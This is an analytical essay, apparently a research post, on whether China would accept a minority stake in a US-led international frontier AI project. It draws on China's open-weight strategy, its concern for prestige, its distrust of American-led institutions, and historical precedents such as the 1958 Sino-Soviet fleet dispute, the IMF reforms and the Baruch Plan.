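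A better sign of influence is that the American company Cursor built its own programming model on a Chinese open-weight one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that this made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Price is a large part of the appeal. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's comparable small model in five of seven tests.

The strategy has earned little money so far. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, and it is hard to charge for models anyone can download. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026 alone.

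Beijing may care more about the influence it gains from open-weight models than about the revenue. Developers who build software around a Chinese model will probably find its successor the easiest one to move to, and in time their habits could set technical standards without any negotiation. But this influence is weaker than control over a paid service, because users can keep running the old version or switch to another open model.

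Open weights also give Beijing something to offer developing countries, whose goodwill Xi has been seeking with promises of shared AI. A government that can't afford American models, or fears that Washington will cut it off, can run a Chinese model on its own computers, and nobody can take the copy back. The offer is limited, since a poor country still needs chips and engineers to run a large model. It is hard to say whether it has won China much diplomatic support, and download figures don't measure that.

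### What a closed project would ask China to give up

Under Forethought's draft treaty, China could not release the project's model weights unless the United States agreed. If China joined, its government would become part-owner of a closed model after years of presenting China as the country that shares its AI.

China could probably keep publishing its best open-weight models until around 2028, when they would reach the treaty's limit on training. After that, Chinese labs could publish only weaker models unless the project approved larger ones. Developers abroad who wanted the best AI would then have to buy it from a project with an American majority.

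This would hurt Chinese companies more than the Chinese state. Gul describes dozens of Chinese companies that train competitive models, compared with three American companies at the frontier. Most of the Chinese companies would have no place in a project that hired one or two developers, which would very likely be American. The state would at least receive a share of the profits. If a joint project earned as much as OpenAI and Anthropic do now, 23% of its revenue would be more than twice what China's six leading AI companies earn together. This comparison overstates China's gain, because members would share profits, which are smaller than revenue, and China would first have to pay for its stake. China might still make more money as a minority owner than as a publisher of free models, but it would lose a source of influence that it controls itself.

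### Whether Chinese developers will stay open

One could object that China wouldn't be giving up much. On this view, Chinese labs publish their weights because they are behind and can't sell closed models, and they will stop when their models are good enough to charge for.

Some companies have become less open. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was tilting further towards closed releases. Meta, which had been the loudest American advocate of open models, also moved towards keeping its newest models closed, though it said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu went the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's R1 and citing DeepSeek as a reason. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese models that the UK's AI Security Institute compared with closed American ones, such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, still had open weights, according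 to NDTV. So there has been no general retreat from openness.

Weak revenue is the most likely reason Chinese developers would stop releasing open-weight models. Start-ups that earn little have to keep raising money to train larger models, and investors may eventually want a product that customers can't download for free. Safety could be another reason, if Beijing came to worry about how people might misuse a powerful Chinese model after its release.

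If Chinese labs closed their models, China would lose less influence abroad by joining a project with closed weights, but it wouldn't necessarily be more willing to join. A lab that stops giving its model away because customers will pay for it has probably become a serious competitor, and a government whose labs can compete has less reason to settle for a minority share. If the labs close their models because they're running out of money, Beijing might instead see a share of someone else's profits as a reasonable trade.

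## National prestige and the refusal of a lower rank

A share of the project's profits could make up for much of what China would lose by joining. Whether it could also make up for a lower rank depends on how much Chinese leaders care about rank for its own sake. Prestige here means the rank that other governments acknowledge a state to hold. Material gain is what a state has whether or not other governments acknowledge it, such as money, chips, working models and safety from attack. The two are easy to confuse because a highly ranked state often gets better terms on everything else.

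To separate them, suppose a junior seat were certain to leave China richer and safer than staying out. In the worked example, joining is worth 35 if every promise is kept, and staying out is worth 26. China would refuse only if it counted the lower rank as a loss of more than 9, nearly a third of the difference between following and parity. That would be a lot of weight to put on rank alone. But if China were only 80% confident in American promises, joining would be worth 29, and a loss of prestige worth just over 3 would be enough for it to refuse. A moderate concern for rank could therefore lead China to refuse when the material case for joining is close, but probably not when it is strong.

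### How states seek rank

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) explains Chinese and Russian foreign policy with social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their own groups to compare well with others. Their later book, *Quest for Status*, describes three ways a state can seek status. It can emulate the leading states in the hope of joining their club, compete with them on the measures by which they rank themselves, or find another measure on which it does better. China's AI policy combines the last two, since its labs are trying to reach the frontier while its leaders present it as the country that shares its models. Accepting a junior seat would be closer to emulation, because China would be entering a club on terms that others had set.

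In the 1990s the Clinton administration made China's entry to bodies such as the World Trade Organization conditional on progress towards democracy and free markets. Larson and Shevchenko write in *Prestige Matters* that China, frustrated at being kept out, competed for prestige instead, but its missile tests in the Taiwan Strait mostly alarmed its neighbours. China then turned to less threatening ways of raising its standing, such as sponsoring talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and President George W. Bush responded with formal summits and "strategic dialogues". They conclude that China contributes more to international cooperation when it expects to gain prestige from doing so.

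Their evidence is a series of historical cases, most of which also have a material explanation. China had reasons to want access to foreign markets and a quiet North Korean border even if neither brought it admiration. Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) tests the role of status statistically. Renshon measured each state's status by the diplomatic missions it received, giving more weight to those from high-ranking states. He found that states with less status than their material strength would predict were more likely to start armed disputes and wars. So rank seems to matter in addition to strength. But embassies are a crude measure of respect, and starting a war is a very different decision from turning down a profitable treaty.

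*Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that whether a state is rising or declining affects the risks it will take for status, and that this helps explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. A rising state can also wait, since its rank may improve without a deal.

### What Chinese officials say about rank

China's official history describes a "century of humiliation" that began with the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and ended with the Communist victory in 1949. During that time, foreign powers took Chinese territory and imposed what Chinese historians call the unequal treaties. The Party bases part of its claim to rule on having ended that period, so a treaty that gave the United States 52% of the votes and China at most 23% would be awkward to defend at home.

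The government has also publicly committed to leading in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Business Standard's *AI should be a global 'symphony', not 'solo performance'* (2026) still describes world leadership as the aim. China would find it hard to claim that leadership as a minority shareholder in a project whose data centres were all in other members' territory.

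Chinese officials ask to be treated as equals, usually in general terms. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the new AI dialogue with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). He also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao denies that China and the United States would form a "G2" to run AI, but he still claims much of a joint leader's position for China by adding that no effective framework can function without both countries.

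Xi's best-known remark on the subject came in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo (Ma and Zhang, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine China Today, used the image to raise the question of rank, asking "who will write the score". Xi also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He was speaking about developing countries, but the phrase would remind a Chinese audience of China's own history.

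None of these statements rules out a minority share. Xi rejected a solo, but an orchestra has a conductor and players with smaller parts, so Beijing could call a US-majority project a symphony if it wanted to join. The statements are also useful for bargaining, because a government that says it can accept only equality may get a better offer. They would bind Chinese leaders only if breaking them hurt them politically at home, and a government that controls its press can usually explain a change of line. China's record of what it has given up for the sake of rank is better evidence.

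### The joint fleet and the radio station of 1958

In 1958 China depended heavily on the Soviet Union. More than 2,400 Soviet specialists worked there, and Moscow was helping it build an atomic bomb. That April the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, proposed a long-wave radio station on the Chinese coast that both countries could use to communicate with submarines in the Pacific. The station would cost about 110 million rubles, and Moscow would pay 70%. Pantsov and Pivovarov (2024) recount in *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* that Mao wanted the station and was happy for both navies to use it, but insisted that China pay for it and own it.

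In June, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, asked Moscow for help building a navy. On 21 July the Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, replied with a proposal for a joint fleet, owned equally by the two countries, with bases along China's coast. Mao was furious, and the next day he lectured Yudin for five hours.

In the Chinese record, *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), Mao tells the ambassador "You never trust the Chinese!" and asks sarcastically whether Moscow would also like joint ownership of China's army, industry and schools. He withdrew China's request for nuclear submarines, saying that China would eventually build its own fleet, so it was not in its interest to "play a minor role". Yet Yudin had offered an equal split, as Goldstein and Salib propose for a merged AI lab. Mao evidently expected the side with the technology to be in charge regardless of formal ownership.

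Khrushchev flew to Beijing on 31 July and denied that he had ever proposed a joint fleet. In the Soviet record, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, Hall of Huaizhentan [Beijing]* (1958), he says that two countries cannot own one fleet, because nobody can fight a war with two commanders. Mao replied that China would refuse a joint fleet even if it had to go without nuclear submarines for ten thousand years. Pantsov and Pivovarov can't settle whether Yudin garbled his instructions, since nobody knows exactly what Khrushchev told him. That matters less here than how Mao answered the offer he thought he had received.

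The two leaders then turned to the radio station. Khrushchev agreed that China should own it and asked only to use it on equal terms. He still offered Soviet credit, part of which China would not have to repay. Mao answered, "If you insist on assistance, then we will not build the station at all." According to Pantsov and Pivovarov, China had been willing to take a loan a few weeks earlier, so Mao's position had hardened after the quarrel over the fleet. On 3 August the two defence ministers signed an agreement on Chinese terms.

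This episode is the closest match to the test case in the records, because Mao turned down Soviet money even though China had already won ownership. But the Soviet share of the station would have been only 77 million rubles, less than 1% of the 11.2 billion rubles' worth of industrial equipment that Moscow then expected to supply by 1965. China gave up little for the sake of pride, and it went on accepting the equipment.

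Refusing the fleet may have done much more harm. In February 1959 Moscow agreed to help China build conventional submarines but not nuclear ones, and in June it cancelled its help with the bomb. China's first nuclear submarine entered service only in 1974. It is unclear how much of this the refusal caused, because relations were deteriorating for other reasons and a joint fleet might not have taught China to build the submarines.

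The fleet is also a poorer test of prestige than the radio station, because Soviet submarines in Chinese ports would have threatened China's independence. Mao told his doctor that the Russians wanted to control China. He also made a material argument for refusing, that China would work harder if Moscow held back its aid. That year he was launching the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrial growth that he expected to take China past Britain within 15 years, so he would also have seen little reason to settle for a junior share.

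The records should be read with some caution. The Chinese minutes come from an official selection of Mao's diplomatic papers, and portraying Mao as a defender of China's sovereignty suits the Party's version of history. Yudin suspected that the Chinese had collected their grievances in advance, so some of the anger may have been for show. But the Soviet record agrees with the Chinese one on the main points.

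Mao's government tolerated some kinds of inferiority to the Soviet Union, but Mao could not stand being supervised. In 1950 and 1951 his government accepted four companies jointly owned with the Soviet Union, though it resented them and was grateful when Khrushchev dissolved them. In 1958 it still wanted most of the Soviet advisers to stay, and Mao compared the Soviet Union to a professor and China to a student, adding that a student may point out the professor's mistakes. But he complained that Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, had behaved like an inspector and treated the Chinese like sons.

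If Xi's government feels the same way, it would object much more to Forethought's terms than to learning from American models. Those terms would let the project inspect Chinese training runs, and a vote that China could not win would decide whether a non-member was in "good standing". Khrushchev concluded years later that he had underestimated the nationalist feelings of Chinese leaders, and an American negotiator who thought only about the division of profits could make the same mistake.

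### Three-way nuclear talks

Since 2019 China has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks to limit nuclear weapons. In February 2026, as New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian warheads, was about to expire, China's foreign ministry called the demand that it join "neither fair nor reasonable" because the three arsenals were on completely different scales (Zhang, *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*, 2026). Two days later the ministry said China would not join "at this stage" (Ahram Online, *China says it will not join nuclear talks 'at this stage'*, 2026). When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio pressed again at the end of the month, a spokeswoman answered that China's forces were "not in the same league" (Yeni Şafak, *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*).

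The invitation to join nuclear arms control would have placed China beside the two nuclear superpowers, which should have appealed to a government that cared mainly about prestige. China instead objected that its arsenal was too small. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, a ratio of about eight to one. Beijing wants large American and Russian cuts before it accepts any limit. Chinese officials call their country one of two leading AI powers when the rank is flattering, but if someone proposed limits on AI, they could just as easily cite its sixteenfold disadvantage in computing power and ask the United States to slow down first.

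Pride could also explain the refusal. A treaty that froze the arsenals at their present size would put an eight-to-one inferiority in writing. To tell the two motives apart, Washington could offer equal ceilings. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, over twice China's whole stockpile, so an equal limit at that level would give China formal parity and room to build. If China still refused, the reason would probably be inspections or a wish to keep its options open. Washington is not publicly known to have made such an offer. China's own proposals treat the three countries alike. Xi calls for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons, and Beijing has suggested that the nuclear powers promise one another not to use them first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026).

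On 19 November 2026 Xi met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen for the three countries' first summit. They agreed to hold dialogues on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis channel. They announced no limits on nuclear arsenals. Xinhua's *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026) highlighted Trump's remark that the three nuclear powers share a special responsibility. So China did take part as one of three great powers when the summit was held on Chinese soil and did not limit its arsenal. Its condition that the other two cut their arsenals first has not changed.

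### Whether equal titles could cover unequal votes

One could reply that rank is largely a matter of form, and that equality of form is easy to grant. By a long-standing diplomatic custom, for example, each country's name comes first in the copy of a treaty it keeps. In a joint AI project, China and the United States could co-chair the board and take turns hosting its meetings, while the votes remained as unequal as Washington wanted.

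There is some evidence for this. Larson and Shevchenko recommend formal summits and strategic dialogues because they symbolise political equality between states, and they think China would take on more responsibility in return for a share of leadership. On nuclear weapons, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* argues that the format of talks matters and that Washington should propose two-way talks with Beijing. The association doesn't give prestige as a reason, but in two-way talks China would at least not be the smallest of three powers.

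China has also accepted modest shares where its formal standing was high. It has about 6% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where it has its own seat on the executive board, and it pays about 9% of the construction costs of ITER, the fusion reactor in France, as a full member. These cases are fairly good evidence that a small percentage alone does not humiliate Beijing. They are little evidence of how China would respond to a project that would close its own frontier programme, because neither body asked it to stop doing anything at home.

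The 1958 talks suggest that reciprocal rights might reassure China of its equal status. Equal ownership of a fleet did not reassure Mao, because he thought the Soviet side would run it. But in the same conversation he offered the Soviet Union the use of every Chinese port in wartime, provided that Chinese forces could also use Soviet bases such as Vladivostok. He wanted this right in the agreement even if China never used it, because it involved "the issue of equality". An AI project could copy this by letting Chinese inspectors visit American data centres whenever American inspectors visited Chinese ones. Making a Chinese official co-chair without granting such rights would be more like offering China equal ownership of a fleet that the other side runs.

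The form of the arrangement also has to remain acceptable once it is made public. A published voting table showing 52% beside 23% could become a grievance in China, however grand the country's title, much as the 1922 naval ratio did in Japan. Requiring both the United States and a group of other members to agree would make the inequality less obvious, but Chinese negotiators would still work out how much their vote counted.

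Forethought's design does badly on formal rank, because New Zealand would be a founder while China would join later by buying shares. Washington could make China a tenth founder without giving up much voting power. If major decisions still needed two-thirds of the founders, now seven of ten, China could not block one without at least three of the others. But a founder would also hold part of the key to the model weights and have access to the kill switches, including those for American data centres. An American president could probably give China the title and the vote, but would find it much harder to give it access to the kill switches.

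## China's reasons to distrust US-led institutions

A generous title would not help China if the other members broke their promises, and in the worked example China needed to be 70% confident that they would keep them. Its experience with American-led bodies and agreements gives it three things to fear. If the others can outvote China, membership is worth less even when everyone keeps their word. If the leader can cut China off from models or chips, a broken promise leaves China with less. If the leader tends to drop rules after others have complied with them, China should be less confident from the start that promises will be kept.

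### Being outvoted

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and gives its members votes roughly in proportion to the money they pay in. Its Articles of Agreement require 85% of the votes to change members' shares. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any such change.

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to a reform that would raise China's voting share from just under 4% to about 6%. The Obama administration had negotiated and supported the reform, under which the United States would lose only a fraction of a percentage point and keep its veto. But Congress had to approve the American part, and it didn't do so until December 2015. By then, members with about 77% of the votes had accepted the reform, still too few for it to take effect. Some Republicans objected to the IMF's lending rules, and in 2014 House Republicans tied their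 consent to an unrelated dispute over American tax rules for political groups. Partly because of that dispute, China waited five years for votes that every government involved had promised it.

The IMF quota increase agreed in 2023 raised every member's quota by half and left their shares unchanged, although China produces roughly a sixth of the world's output. Under Forethought's terms for a joint AI project, the United States could block any major decision, so a president might agree to give China more say and then fail to get it through Congress.

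While the IMF reform was stalled, China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi proposed in 2013 and which opened in January 2016. Its articles require three-quarters of the votes and two-thirds of the governors to increase its capital, choose or remove its president, or amend the articles. China has about 26.5% of the votes, about 1.5 points more than it needs for a veto. The United States has a similar margin in the IMF, which it did most to create.

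China's finance ministry said in 2015 that it had not sought a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and that its voting share might fall as more countries joined. The bank has admitted more than a hundred countries, but China still has a veto. Both of the bank's presidents have been Chinese. Britain, France and Germany joined despite American objections, but the United States stayed out, itself turning down a small share in a body led by its rival.

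China never left the IMF, though. It took the larger share when it came and kept lending through its own bank. China hedged because it feared being outvoted, and it could do so within the rules, since the IMF doesn't stop members from setting up other lenders. Forethought's project would forbid the equivalent hedge, an independent frontier programme.

### Being cut off

In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, for which Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, cited Chinese spying and human rights abuses. It bars NASA from spending money to "collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" without specific permission from Congress. Congress has renewed it every year in spending bills. Later versions allow exceptions if the FBI certifies that a project carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

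In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said publicly that China hoped to take part in the International Space Station. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. It had planned a station since 1992 and approved Tiangong in 2010, before the Wolf Amendment passed, so the law didn't create this competitor. It did remove any reason for China to reconsider. In 2013 NASA officials applied the law to bar Chinese scientists from a conference on planets around other stars, but Wolf told them they had misread it, since it didn't cover meetings involving many countries.

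The export controls on chips began in October 2022. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that in certain technologies the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Its earlier aim had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. The limits then changed repeatedly:

- Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to comply with the 2022 rules, and Washington banned its sale to China in October 2023.
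- Nvidia designed a slower one still, the H20. The government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them.
- Washington then allowed sales of the H200, which is much better than either.

A Chinese company planning a data centre could not have predicted any of this. But the controls didn't break a promise to China. When China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that it was protecting its national security, which the organisation's rules allow. The controls are better evidence that Washington will use China's dependence on American technology than that it breaks agreements. Some of the changes went in China's favour, but that would be little comfort to a junior member if its supply of chips still depended on the views of whoever was in office.

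In June 2026 Washington also restricted foreign access to AI models. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, and covered Anthropic's foreign staff. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, it did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to ensure compliance. The company said the government had given it no details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

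Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so few Chinese users can have lost lawful access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order matters more because of how it treated US allies. Canadians, Britons and Japanese lost access along with everyone else, and their countries would be founders of Forethought's proposed project. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. If Washington gives its allies no warning, a Chinese ministry that relied on the project's models could hardly expect better treatment.

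A treaty would protect the project's members better than a contract with a company protected Anthropic's foreign customers, because breaking a treaty with eight allies would have more serious consequences for Washington than sending an order to a company. But Forethought's project would probably hire an American company, and the Commerce Department could send that company the same order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, but that would help only if the people running them were willing to ignore an American order.

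### Rules that the leader drops

The nuclear deal with Iran is the closest precedent for a state giving up capability in exchange for American promises. Iran agreed to it in 2015 with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the others lifted sanctions. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew, arguing that the deal was too weak and too short, and restored US sanctions.

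China was a party to the Iran nuclear deal, and the restored American sanctions threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. China's state oil company pulled out of a large Iranian gas project in 2019. China therefore lost business because the United States had left an agreement that China was still keeping.

Chinese foreign ministry documents list the Iran deal with other agreements that Washington has left, including the Paris climate agreement. The list suggests that an American signature may last only until the next president, but the ministry would make that point whether or not China's leaders had changed their plans because of it. Beijing still seems willing to make agreements with a partner it distrusts when it can reverse what it gives up. In January 2020, less than two years after President Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, China signed a trade deal with him. It agreed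 to buy goods and change some rules, and could stop doing either if Washington broke its side.

Iran could partly reverse its concessions. In 2019 it began exceeding the limits set by the 2015 nuclear deal, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It suffered for this in June 2025, when the United States bombed its enrichment sites. If China closed its frontier AI programme for five years, it would still have its engineers and many of its chips, but it would be trying to catch up with a project that had kept improving its models.

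A ratified treaty is only slightly harder for the United States to leave than the Iran deal, which was a set of political commitments that the Senate never approved. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, in 2002 after giving six months' notice. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the same way in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating and complaining that the treaty did not cover China's missiles.

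Forethought's interim arrangements could last until 2045, which would span five American presidential elections. If each election left a 90% chance that the next administration would keep the promises made to China, the chance that they survived all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. China needs 70% in the example, which would require a chance of about 93% at each election. The calculation is crude because a promise broken in 2041 would harm China less than one broken in 2029, and the arrangements would end sooner if AGI came early. But it shows why China might refuse even if it completely trusted the current president.

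### Galileo and ITER

China's record in projects that the United States did not lead helps separate distrust of Washington from distrust of junior membership in general. In October 2003 China joined Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, which was meant as an independent alternative to the American GPS, and promised €200 million. The agreement gave China no access to Galileo's encrypted service, which is reserved for governments and is the most useful to armed forces. China had a seat in the body that managed early development, but the EU closed that body at the end of 2006. When private investors then backed out, the EU paid for the satellites itself and kept the main contracts and decisions for Europeans.

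China began its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, well before it joined Europe's Galileo project as a junior partner. It launched two test satellites in 2000 and applied for radio frequencies the same year. When the partnership disappointed it, China put its effort into BeiDou, which has covered the whole world since 2020. Some of the frequencies BeiDou later used overlapped with Galileo's encrypted service, and the Europeans complained about this for years.

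The fusion reactor ITER, which seven members are building in southern France, went much better. The European Union pays five-elevenths of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one-eleventh each. Members mostly contribute parts instead of cash, so much of China's money goes to Chinese factories. Every member has a right to the technical knowledge the project produces. The most important decisions must be unanimous, so China can veto them despite its 9% share of the costs. China signed the ITER agreement in 2006 and has remained a member.

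| | Galileo | ITER | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share | €200 million promised | 9% of construction costs | At most 23% |
| What China could learn or use | No access to the encrypted service | All the technical knowledge | Models it pays to use, without the weights |
| China's say in major decisions | None after the EU took over | A veto | No veto |
| China's own programme | Continued | Continues | Stops at the training limit |

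ITER's members had less to fear from one another than Galileo's partners did. No country had a working fusion power plant to protect, and knowing how to build one would have little military use for decades. By contrast, Galileo's encrypted signal could guide missiles as soon as it worked. Frontier AI is much more like Galileo's signal, because it already has military uses and the leading country already has it.

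ITER's treaty also commits the host, the European Union, to stay, while any other member may withdraw after ten years. The United States has been a less reliable partner. It left an earlier phase of the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, but Congress then cut its contribution for 2008 to almost nothing. The project carried on because the Americans were paying only one-eleventh of the costs and the site was in France. If Congress made a similar cut to a joint AI project in which the United States held 52%, the project might collapse even if China wanted to stay.

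### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's latest response to American-led bodies is to found an international organization for AI. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

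No member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, and according to The Business Times' *Waico*, the West tends to dismiss the organisation as a show. Only seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have signed, according to Sytnik (2026) in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("the intellectual majority"), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. India is the most important absentee. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, thinks India might join if the Chinese-led organisation proved to be truly multilateral and gave members influence over its decisions. China would have much the same reason to hesitate over an American-led body.

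On paper, China has given itself very little power, since each member has one vote. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend. With only that many voting, 18 votes, including those of small states such as Dominica, Togo and Brunei, could carry a decision against China.

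That does not show that China would accept being outvoted in a joint project. WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and its work is mostly aligning standards, training people and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. It doesn't require China to open its labs or stop training models. China also has influence beyond its vote. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents. Sytnik notes that WAICO has no cap on what a single donor may give, no permanent independent body of technical experts, and no compulsory arbitration of disputes. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places, and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. A member that depended on such help would probably not vote against China often. Mao objected to the joint fleet in 1958 on similar grounds.

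The organisation was only starting up in late 2026. China was the first to ratify the agreement, its foreign ministry announced on 9 November, according to Xinhua, and Russia's government accepted it later that month, Vesti reported. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. The Russian business site Klerk reports that it took effect on 26 November, but Klerk does not name a third country, and Russia's own acceptance took effect the same day. Members have already held a first summit in Beijing, where an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

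WAICO does little to improve China's outside option because it is no substitute for a share in the best models. It may make joining an American-led project more awkward, since the WAICO agreement commits members to encouraging open-source AI and Forethought's project would keep its best models closed. Countries may also find it hard to stay in both American-led and Chinese-led bodies. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June and WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in Pax Silica if they also join the rival Chinese system.

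On 15 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in People's Daily that China would welcome the United States as a member of WAICO, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and the United States would have one of its 38 votes. If Washington ignored the invitation, it would be showing the same caution that it would be asking China to overcome by joining a US-led project.

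### The American reply

American officials would say they have as much reason to distrust China as China has to distrust the United States. In the trade deal of January 2020, for example, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought about 57% of the total it had committed to, and none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it.

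Washington would add two cases that resemble a joint project more closely. In September 2015 Xi and Obama promised that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later a senior US National Security Agency official said China was breaking that promise. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against most of China's claims in the South China Sea, under a UN convention that China had ratified. China said the tribunal had no jurisdiction and ignored the ruling. A joint project would rely on members accepting decisions that went against them. The United States is not in a strong position to press this point, though, because it has never ratified the convention.

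On AI, Washington can point to the fraudulent accounts that Chinese labs allegedly used to copy Claude. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

I think much of the American complaint about Chinese cheating is justified, but it makes a deal harder without making China any less afraid. An American government that expects China to cheat will want more inspections of Chinese data centres and closer control of the weights, the terms that would make China easiest to cut off. In the same way, Congress passed the Wolf Amendment because of Chinese spying, and China could then cite it as proof that Americans would never share.

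China can also cut off other countries' supplies, which weakens its claim to be the only exposed party. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. When it began requiring licences to export some of these metals in April 2025, carmakers abroad had to halt production within weeks. It announced much wider controls that October and suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met. Inside a joint project, China could threaten to restrict exports again if the United States broke its promises. The threat would weaken each year as other countries opened mines and refineries.

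## How other trailing powers answered offers of junior status

Other trailing powers have faced a choice similar to China's. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain in 1922, and Britain accepted a lesser share in the American bomb project in 1943. The Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Western Europe accepted a minority of the votes in Intelsat in 1964. All four had to judge how well they could do alone and what would protect them if the leader changed its mind.

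### The Soviet Union and the atomic bomb, 1946

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new United Nations commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could endanger world security, license and inspect the rest, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than any government to recognise secret weapons work. A member would therefore have had to give up any bomb programme of its own, much as members of Forethought's project would give up independent frontier training.

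The Baruch Plan was to take effect in stages, in an order that favoured the United States. The Americans, who had the only atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of their stock only once a control system was working and punishments were in place. Before then, the Soviet Union would have had to admit surveyors and inspectors and stop unlicensed atomic work. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, later terms left the UN commission to decide when each stage was complete. Baruch defended American caution by saying that before a country gives up winning weapons "it must have more than words to reassure it", and the Soviet Union could have made the same argument about giving up its chance to build a bomb.

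Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, which under the UN Charter let each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block the punishment of any state, including itself. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. The change would have bound the United States too, but the Soviet Union had more to fear because it had few friends in the UN. That December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses this American majority in explaining why the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan in July. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that many other delegates privately called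 the veto clause "unrealistic".
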